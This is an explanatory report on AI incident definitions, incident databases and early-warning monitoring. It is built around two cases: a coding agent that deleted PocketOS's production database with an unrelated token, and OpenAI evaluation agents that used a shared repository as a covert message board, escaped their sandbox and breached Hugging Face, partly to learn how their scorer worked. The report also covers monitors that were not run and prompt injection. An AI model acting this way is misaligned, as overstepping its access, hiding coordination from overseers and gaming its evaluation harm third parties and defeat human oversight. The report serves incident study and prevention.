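# Incident databases and early-warning monitoring for AI agents

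## What counts as an incident, a near miss and a warning

An incident database collects structured entries on events in which a technology caused harm or came close to it. Early-warning monitoring means searching those entries, and the raw traces behind them, for problems that have not yet done serious damage. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) credits systematic incident monitoring with making aviation, nuclear power, healthcare and drugs safer. It argues that AI still lacks both the institutions for consistent reporting and the methods for interpreting the reports that exist.

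The need is greatest for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's payment system, to take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. A chatbot's wrong answer causes damage only if someone acts on it, but an agent may act on its own wrong conclusion, for example by deleting a file.

### What a run leaves behind

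A run is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the last action. During the run, the software around the model logs the prompts, the model's written reasoning, and each tool call and its result. Other machines keep their own records. A network gateway logs connections, and a service that the agent signs in to logs which credential requested which operation.

AI developers can see what their agents wrote and what calls they made, but only the company whose systems an agent accessed can see what those calls did there, as a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga points out in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Reconstructing the whole event therefore requires traces from both.

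Failed actions belong in the log too, because a blocked attempt may leave no other trace. According to a summary in the National Law Review, recent US government guidance recommends that developers preserve rejected actions and tool calls when they investigate an incident.

### From event to action

A warning is any log entry, record, alert or staff observation that pointed to a problem before the harm occurred. It can prevent harm only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

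When an event happens, software logs it. A person or a program then writes a record, a structured entry that gives the date, the system, the behaviour and the consequence. In the next step, linking, someone decides whether two records concern the same event or separate events with the same underlying behaviour. Analysts can then screen the linked records for behaviour that recurs more often than expected. The expected number depends on exposure, the amount of agent activity in which the event could have occurred. Ten unauthorised deletions in a thousand runs is a much higher rate than ten in ten million. A signal is a pattern strong enough to deserve investigation, though it does not yet prove a problem.

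If a count, score or severity crosses a preset threshold, a person or system receives an alert. The recipient may escalate it, which means passing it to someone with authority to stop the activity. At a review, people with access to past records decide whether to start, continue or resume an activity, or whether to go ahead with a release. The last step is an action, such as ending the run, revoking a credential or delaying a release.

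In practice, warnings can skip steps. A single serious log entry can trigger an alert without any screening, and an engineer who notices something odd may go directly to a manager. A warning can also stop at any step.

### Three definitions of an incident

Whether a database records an event as an incident depends on the definition it uses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. It defines incidents as events that caused real-world harm, plus near misses that could have caused it but did not. Participants at a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) were still discussing the need for consistent terminology, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

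The AI Incident Database is a public archive that editors build from published sources. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm event, affecting people, property or the environment, in which an AI system played an important role. The definition includes "alleged" because the editors record documented allegations and do not rule on every fact. To judge the system's role, they apply a but-for test, which asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

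Their definition of near harm is narrower than the everyday one. The system must have helped to create a chain of events that could readily have led to harm, and something independent of the system must have broken the chain. It is near harm when a nearby worker cuts the power to a dangerously moving robot, but usually not when the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. Hazards and vulnerabilities without a qualifying event are classed separately as "issues".

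The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, draws its line elsewhere. In the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an incident requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
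- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Hazards include much more than near misses, because an event can be a hazard even if nothing came close to going wrong. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains that the drafters also left each jurisdiction free to choose which incidents and hazards to address.

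The newest definition is of the "SI control incident". It comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which here refers to the same technologies as "artificial intelligence" and doesn't imply greater capability. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace the old term with the new one, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

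An SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. The policies may be explicit or implicit, and the incident need not harm an outside party. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

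The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident under the existing federal definition, in which a computer system or its information is the target. Anthropic and Microsoft had asked for something similar, telling NIST that the federal definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

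The database and the OECD start from harm, while the US agencies start from a breached limit. A hiring system that discriminates exactly as its operator configured it can be an incident for the database and the OECD, but it is not a control incident. An agent that goes outside its task and reads files it shouldn't, without hurting anyone, can be a control incident but is at most an issue or a hazard under the other definitions. The US approach is better for early warning because limits are often breached before anyone is harmed. However, it depends heavily on the operator having written the limits down. Otherwise, people will argue afterwards about what the implicit limits were.

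### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. The main source for what happened next is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane.

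By his account, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Someone at PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but it allowed every operation in Railway's interface, including deletion. The agent deleted the production database with a single request, with no confirmation step. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so the request deleted them too, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

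The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms, his customers, rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later helped recover data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*.

Crane is one party to a dispute, and he blames both Cursor and Railway. He also gives too much weight to what he calls the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would stay within staging. A language model will produce a plausible explanation when someone asks for one, and the Mitiga executive advises in TechRadar treating an agent's account of itself as a claim, not as evidence. Railway's log of the request would be better evidence of what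 the agent did, though it could not show why.

All three definitions cover the case. The database lists it as an incident. So does the OECD's monitor, on the ground that the harm was realised and not just potential, as the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* explains. (A language model wrote that entry, and it shows. It gives a "30-hour outage", whereas in Crane's post thirty hours is how long Railway had gone without telling him whether it could recover the data. It also files a car-rental software company under real estate.)

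The deletion qualifies under the US definition because nobody had instructed it and it broke the limits of the task. The rule that the agent quoted back to Crane prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, but the agent had used the hosting provider's interface instead. A definition limited to explicit policies might therefore have excluded the deletion, but the US definition also covers implicit ones.

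### A failed escape and a planted instruction

The definitions differ on events that cause no harm. Suppose an agent under evaluation tries to reach the internet from its sandbox, the isolated environment in which its developers run it, and the network block holds. Atherton and McGregor would probably not list this as an incident, because a built-in safeguard worked and they presume against including failures that stay within testing. They can include failed exploit attempts, but only if a real target was already part of a documented chain of events that could credibly have led to harm. An agent that had partly broken into another company's server might pass that test, but the agent whose first connection was blocked would not.

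The OECD could count the attempt as a hazard if it might plausibly have led to harm. But its monitor draws on news reports, which are unlikely to cover an attempt that was blocked.

The attempt fits best under the US agencies' definitions, as a near miss. It might even be a full control incident. If the operator had told the agent not to probe the network, the agent broke an explicit policy whether or not the block held. That would be a control incident if to "compromise" a policy means to break it, but the definition could also mean defeating the control behind the policy. An agent that got past one inner barrier and stopped at the next is easier to classify as a control incident, because a control failed and the definition doesn't require that an outside party be affected.

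Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, and an agent that reads the page obeys it and sends out a customer's files. Security specialists call this prompt injection. It counts as an incident for the database, and Atherton and McGregor give the example of someone manipulating a support chatbot into handing over control of an account. The OECD's wording also covers it if one of the four harms follows. NIST, NSA and CISA exclude it because they count an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it.

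The count of control incidents excludes these attacks because it is meant to show how often agents depart from their mandate on their own, and a wave of attacks would obscure that. NIST may also deal with such attacks separately. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering a two-part update to its general incident guidance, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and possibly another on misuse and malfunction.

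The Mitiga executive, whose company has a commercial interest in the matter, calls the exclusion a blind spot. For a company that only uses agents, the complaint is reasonable, because it loses its files whether or not the agent was following a planted instruction. When the first alert arrives, nobody may know whether the agent read such an instruction, and a team that records only control incidents would have to find out before it could record the case.

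### Deployed agents and agents under test

"Deployed" covers both agents that a developer gives to customers, like the one at PocketOS, and agents that a company's own staff use for their work, like OpenAI's internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal agents' runs over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity. No conversation outside the company's own tests reached the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts came from staff deliberately provoking misbehaviour, so the figure does not measure how often the agents misbehaved unprompted.

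Strictly speaking, the word "incident" does not cover agents in training or evaluation, but they supply much of the evidence. TechRadar counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by such agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party. A separate tally by the same TechRadar writer exceeds 80, but its method is unpublished. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, and an internal-only research model was the main driver of the breach. The US guidance is aimed particularly at agents of this sort, according to a CISA statement in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

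More of the evidence comes from developers' tests than from customers' use for several reasons. Developers can log a test from end to end, they loosen safeguards to find out what a model can do, and some publish the results. Customers mostly keep the corresponding records inside their own companies.

Evidence from tests may not apply directly to deployed agents. An agent told to find security holes, with some of its safeguards off, will attack systems more readily than one that books travel. OpenAI claims in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails on its production systems would have detected the incident as unsafe, though this is the company's assessment of its own safeguards. Still, the incident affected Hugging Face even though it happened during a test, and an agent that gets around a barrier in testing has shown that it is capable of doing so.

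### Recorded, seen, known to the person who decides

People often say after an incident that a company "knew", which can mean three things. The first is that a warning was recorded, even if no human opened the log. A timestamp in the log proves only this much. The second is that someone saw the warning, perhaps an engineer with no authority over the run. A reply or a ticket shows this. The third is that the person who decides whether the run continues knew of the warning at the time. To establish that, an investigator needs something like minutes or an approval that mentions the warning.

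A warning about Cursor's agents was public before the PocketOS incident. Crane writes that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting that is supposed to restrict an agent to reading until the user approves its plan. An agent had deleted files after a user told it not to run anything. Crane cites this warning after his own loss, but he does not say that he knew of it when he decided to let the agent work on his company's code, a decision it might have changed.

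In late May 2026, an internal OpenAI team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* says that staff did not raise the alarm. A later alert, on 27 June, reached people who could have stopped the evaluation, but they looked into it and let the run continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

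## The warnings recorded before the Hugging Face breach

The observation in late May and the alert of 27 June were part of a longer series of warnings. The series began in April 2026, when an agent left a file in a place meant only for fetching software, and ended on 20 July, when OpenAI found that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the fullest account. All the agents involved were in training or internal evaluation, and none was working for a customer.

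The report is OpenAI's account of its own failure. The company dates many of the agents' actions to the minute but gives little detail about its staff. It does not name the team that noticed a problem in May or quote any of that team's messages.

### The shared repository

Many of the tasks OpenAI sets its agents require installing software. To keep the sandboxes from contacting the public internet for this, OpenAI ran its own installation of Artifactory, JFrog's repository for software packages, and let the agents fetch packages from there. Artifactory had internet access so that it could download the packages, and many agents used the same login for it. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart therefore shared a service that was connected to the internet, although many of them were not supposed to have internet access.

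The breach arose from ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks that tests whether a model can attack software through a particular vulnerability. Some of the tasks may be impossible, and before the incident there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI had reduced safeguards for the evaluation, including the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products.

The table below is based on the technical report and OpenAI's accompanying blog post. "Reconstructed" means that investigators worked out the event afterwards and neither account shows anyone noticing it at the time.

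| Date (2026) | What happened | Who or what noticed | How staff understood it | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent wrote a file to Artifactory, the first known case | Reconstructed | – | – |
| 8 May | An agent in training tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed | Reconstructed | – | – |
| 12–13 May | Agents in training left notes for one another, and others found them | Reconstructed | – | – |
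| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet and used the notes as a message board | An internal team | Not stated; OpenAI says the wider implications were not yet understood in early July | No action reported |
| 26 June | Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory | Reconstructed after 5 July | – | – |
| 27 June | Agents scanned the research network | A security monitoring tool | Activity from an ExploitGym run that used Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
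| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic caused an outage | Monitoring systems, then responders | An administrator-level compromise of Artifactory | Rebuilt Artifactory, revoked credentials, resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new board | Reconstructed | – | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI, as a customer | A possible risk to OpenAI's own data | Contacted Hugging Face on 17 July |
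| 19 July | Agents misused Artifactory credentials | A security monitoring tool | Unexpected model behaviour, with no known link to Hugging Face | Began stopping ExploitGym and found the link the next day |

### Notes in the repository

On 8 May, an agent in a training run was given a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because the agent could not reach the Google Drive files it needed. The agent kept looking for a way around the block. It tried and failed to get online through Artifactory, but the attempt left a file in the repository. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a protein database file deliberately left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes on 13 May and wrote their own. The shared login already let them write files, so they did not have to break into anything.

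These events are warnings only in hindsight. OpenAI could reconstruct them because traces survived, but it has not said that anyone saw them in early May. The file of 20 April appears only in the timeline at the end of the technical report, because the report's narrative starts with the events of 8 May.

By 26 May, agents were getting online through Artifactory, partly by using information from the board. This time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access around that date. Metz and Stone write in the Bloomberg story *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI "knew as far back as late May". That is true in the sense that somebody at the company saw it. Neither of OpenAI's accounts shows what the team did with its observation, or that anyone told the people in charge of the training runs or the later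 evaluations.

The missed chance in May probably did more harm than leave a security hole unpatched, because the model that later drove the breach was in training while the message board and the internet route existed. OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found that agents had occasionally learned to improvise ways of communicating and that training had reinforced this behavior. It thinks this probably made the agents more likely to use Artifactory as a message board during the July evaluation. Stopping the training runs in May to deal with the notes might have changed the model itself, though OpenAI does not claim this.

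Some of the activity in May already involved Hugging Face. On 13 May, an agent looking for the protein file used an access token that a Hugging Face user had left exposed online. On 26 May, agents found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. These agents had internet access for their tasks through a separate service that was supposed to control how they used it. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July breach.

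The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story from September, reports that an outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found new evidence that OpenAI's agents had compromised two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought it looked like an attempt to map or test the network, but stressed that nothing showed a breach. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had told Hugging Face privately about the new findings.

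Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching this behaviour in May could have prevented the July breach. That would have required someone to act on the finding. There is reason to doubt that anyone would have, because staff investigated the alert of 27 June and the evaluation continued anyway.

### The alert of 27 June

On the evening of 26 June (all times are UTC), agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory and created their own accounts. The next day, a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for network services that respond. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and to get further into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

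OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. A port sweep may have seemed normal for agents whose job was to attack software, but this is a guess.

This was probably the best opportunity to prevent the breach. Two weeks beforehand, the responders had identified the right evaluation and knew that agents that should have been isolated were exchanging messages. But they seem to have missed the agents' administrator access, which OpenAI reports finding only on 5 July. In the meantime, the agents used it to run their own commands on the Artifactory server and shared the results on the board.

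OpenAI described the responders' findings in August, when everyone at the company knew what the message board was. The original ticket may have described it less clearly, perhaps as odd traffic between an evaluation and the repository. If so, the decision to continue was more understandable than it now looks. Only the ticket would show whether this is so, and OpenAI has not published it.

### The outage and the restart

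Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory and took it down. While restoring it, responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and changes to the configuration, and they opened a security incident. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version came online early on 6 July. It blocked the route to administrator access, and new research workloads no longer received the shared login. OpenAI told JFrog about the vulnerability the same day and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

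This was quick and competent as a response to a software flaw. But the same models went back to the same evaluation, including the tasks nobody had ever solved, and they still shared a repository. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, and by that afternoon they were leaving each other messages in a new form.

It is unclear how much the staff who rebuilt Artifactory knew about the message board. On 5 August, OpenAI researchers described the events at Black Hat, a security conference. According to Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026), they said that the agents brought the board back after engineers had shut it down. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI cleared the board and believed it had fixed the problem. Both accounts suggest that somebody knew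 about the board when it was removed.

Three weeks later, OpenAI wrote in its blog post that the rebuild had cleared the board only as a side effect. In the technical report, OpenAI added that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". The accounts are compatible if some engineers knew about the board and their leaders did not, or if the reporters condensed what they heard at the conference.

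The statement covers only the leaders, not everyone at OpenAI. The internal team had seen message-board activity in late May, and responders connected the board to ExploitGym on 27 June, eight days before the security incident was opened. The old notes may also have been readable on 5 July, because OpenAI had preserved Artifactory's storage before rebuilding it.

### The breach, 8–13 July

The best evidence on the scale of the breach comes from outside OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

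OpenAI reportedly launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym experiments that started on 8 July. One of them, stuck on an impossible task, set up the main message board that evening. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and exchanged over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

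Agents first found a way into Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July. By that afternoon, roughly 60% of the traffic on the board was about the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this phase joined the attack soon after finding out about it.

The agents had already worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

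By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The reconstruction starts before the breach because it includes a first stage, in which the agents used other companies' systems as a launchpad. Hugging Face worked partly from its own platform logs, so its reconstruction provides independent support for OpenAI's dates.

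The agents' written reasoning at the time contained further warnings, some of them explicit. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another called the board's activity "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors, automated systems that read an agent's reasoning and actions and flag misbehaviour, but did not run them on these evaluations.

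OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to recognise this sort of behaviour after studying the incident. The company also had much earlier notice in practice, because its staff first saw the board more than six weeks before the breach.

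Activity in the main wave of the attack dropped on 12 July because many agent runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. The investigators do not know why so many runs ended at the same point, and nobody at OpenAI or Hugging Face is known to have stopped them. Other agents continued into 13 July.

### What the outside investigators could check

The three investigators spent six days on site at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, far more than an outside group would normally see. There was too much to read by hand, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained actions that the agents under investigation had disguised, though only on a small scale.

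The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

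OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts that the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later. The inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation process. The investigators did not see the company's technical report before publication and did not check its claims.

Their findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did in July, but they contain almost nothing about what people at OpenAI saw or decided beforehand. OpenAI is still the main source for the observation in late May, the advice of 27 June and the restart on 7 July. The company says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but it does not say whether those findings covered its staff's decisions.

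### A week without knowing

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced a breach, which it attributed to an "autonomous AI agent system", according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI had run a large hacking evaluation during the days of the breach but had not yet connected the two.

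After the breach, agents turned to OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and an alert about that activity, not the breach itself, finally led OpenAI to them. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory credentials, and staff later traced the requests to ExploitGym. They began stopping the active runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's clusters and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

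On 20 July, OpenAI compared credentials with Hugging Face and concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the next day. In the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) points out that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later.

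OpenAI says the attack on its own infrastructure played no part in the breach of Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked that infrastructure, the alert of 19 July would not have gone off. OpenAI would probably still have learned of its agents' role, but from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

### Who knew what

Since July, public accounts have traced the warnings to earlier dates. In the first weeks, they began with the escape attempts of 9 July. The Decoder reports that Reuters had heard of earlier red flags even then. An agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get around internal restrictions. Sources familiar with OpenAI's training procedures also told Reuters that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default. An unnamed employee told TIME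 that models had escaped from sandboxes before and that the company always tried to patch the holes.

The Black Hat talk in early August moved the start of the activity back to May. The technical report then added that staff had noticed some of it. WIRED picked this up in late August, writing that employees had spotted the covert message board "months before" the hack. By OpenAI's dates, they spotted it about six and a half weeks before the breach, and the agents had left their first notes two months before the breach.

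OpenAI has not been entirely consistent about whether it should have acted on these warnings sooner. In the technical report, it writes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post of the same day it writes "should". By using "should", OpenAI concedes that its staff ought to have responded sooner, whereas "could" leaves open whether they acted reasonably on what they knew. In the same passage of the post, OpenAI also lists weaknesses in its response to early warnings among the causes of the incident.

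Another incident came to light in September. Nolan (2026) reports in the Fortune article *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. The wiki clearly resembles the Artifactory board, but the late disclosure does not prove that OpenAI knew about it early. OpenAI may have discovered the activity while reviewing its logs after July, in which case it could not have served as a warning.

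The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the incident because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*). The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The reporters saw the messages. The employees, whom the article does not name, said that OpenAI introduced no additional security protocols in response.

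These emails are not in the table because the article gives no exact date for them. Unlike the other warnings, they concerned a gap in monitoring rather than something an agent had done, so the executives could not have learned from them that agents were leaving notes in Artifactory. But the emails reached people with the authority to change how OpenAI ran its tests, and neither the observation in May nor the alert of 27 June is known to have reached such people. The emails also appear to have been right, since the July evaluations ran without chain-of-thought monitors.

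Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, were responsible for many day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. OpenAI's technical report does not name any of the three or say who approved the restart on 7 July.

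## Public databases of AI agent incidents

The public learned of the Hugging Face breach from company statements and the press. Most public incident databases rely on the same kinds of sources and contain very little of what companies keep in their own logs. Four databases cover all AI systems: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, the AIAAIC Repository and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Three newer ones cover only agents.

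### From event to entry

An entry in the AI Incident Database starts when somebody submits a source, usually a news article. Mengesha and colleagues report that the database had received 5,866 submissions by about May 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, though some run keyword alerts. The database's coverage therefore depends partly on what a fairly small group of people reads.

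Under the guide by Atherton and McGregor, a human editor then checks whether the event already has a record. The editor adds any later article, lawsuit or regulator's finding about the same event to that record as a further "report". If the event is new, the editor checks that it meets the database's definition of an incident and that at least one source supports the essential facts. The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and fills in the date, developer, deployer, harmed parties and systems involved.

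Because the database counts events, its editors have to decide where one event ends and the next begins. They can treat a coordinated campaign as one incident and still give part of it a separate record if that part has its own victim, date or mechanism. The Hugging Face breach is recorded as one incident even though it also affected other companies, while Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure about models that attacked real companies during evaluations was split into several. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page has separate entries for a model that scanned about 9,000 internet targets and a software package that ran on 15 real systems. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a review of more than 750 incidents, reports that some patterns of incident are structurally ambiguous and hard to index.

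The database held 1,460 incidents in about May 2026. Its identifiers had reached 1629 for events dated July, but the total may be lower because editors retire duplicates.

The OECD leaves most of these decisions to language models. Its data comes from Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. The OECD described the next steps as follows in a version of its method from September 2025:

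1. A small model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
2. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common label among the articles becomes the label of the event.
3. Another model, o3-mini, reads three articles from prominent outlets and writes the title, the summary and fields such as harm type, severity, country and affected group.
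4. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether any of them should be grouped with the new one.

The OECD does not verify the news reports. It adds articles to an event for only four days and acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards around May 2026. On 15 November 2026, its live list showed about 19,027 incidents and hazards combined, roughly 4,500 more. Some entries are hard to defend as events. The hazards from that week include a warning by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton at a summit in Dublin and India's decision to fund a satellite network for electronic intelligence. A Microsoft outage counts as an incident even though the company denied that AI had caused it. The explanations attached to these entries also include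 categories that the 2025 method lacks, such as "complementary information", so the OECD has evidently changed its classifier, which makes comparisons over time less reliable.

AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later opened to the public, according to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*. People curate it by hand, and it covers "controversies" as well as incidents, including those over algorithms and automation that may not involve AI. AIAAIC is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash, according to its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. *Why We Need to Know More* (2022) compared the fields of several databases. At the time, AIAAIC gave the year, country, sector and operator, while the AI Incident Database also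 had fields for beginning and ending dates and the system's level of autonomy. The year alone is not enough to establish whether a warning came before or after a decision.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* reclassifies the AI Incident Database's records by cause, type of risk and severity, and collects no incidents of its own. Its published summary classifies 51% of incidents as intentional and only 2% as happening before deployment. The 2% figure is low partly because the database by default excludes failures that stay inside a test, so the tracker contains little evidence about agents from testing. The tracker also inherits every gap in the database, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

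### The Hugging Face breach in two databases

The AI Incident Database has one record of the breach, *Incident 1604*. The OECD's monitor has at least three: *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (25 July 2026), *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (26 July 2026), and *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (28 July 2026).

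| | AI Incident Database (24 November 2026) | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | One, with 12 reports attached | At least three |
| Date of the breach | 11 July, which the editor inferred from Hugging Face's account | 11–13 July in one entry, 22 July in another |
| Harmed parties | OpenAI and Hugging Face | "Business" |
| Systems | GPT-5.6 Sol, an unidentified pre-release model, ExploitGym and others | An OpenAI agent |
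| Type of harm | Described in prose | Economic or property; reputational |
| Reason for inclusion | None given | A machine-written explanation |
| Later findings | Dated notes, the last for 25 September | A new entry for the Modal Labs customer |

The date of 22 July cannot be right, because OpenAI had publicly admitted its role the day before. Sorting the monitor's entries by date would therefore place the breach after its disclosure. The model that wrote the summary probably took the date from the news coverage.

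All three entries fall within four days of one another, so the four-day limit on adding articles does not explain the duplicates. The step that compares summaries should have grouped them. Another entry in the monitor, dated 14 September, covers escapes by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents and appears to count earlier breaches again.

The OECD monitor has an entry for the customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Incident 1604 in the other database does not list the customer among the harmed parties, although the editors attached a Reuters story about the customer. A researcher who searched the harmed-party field would miss that case.

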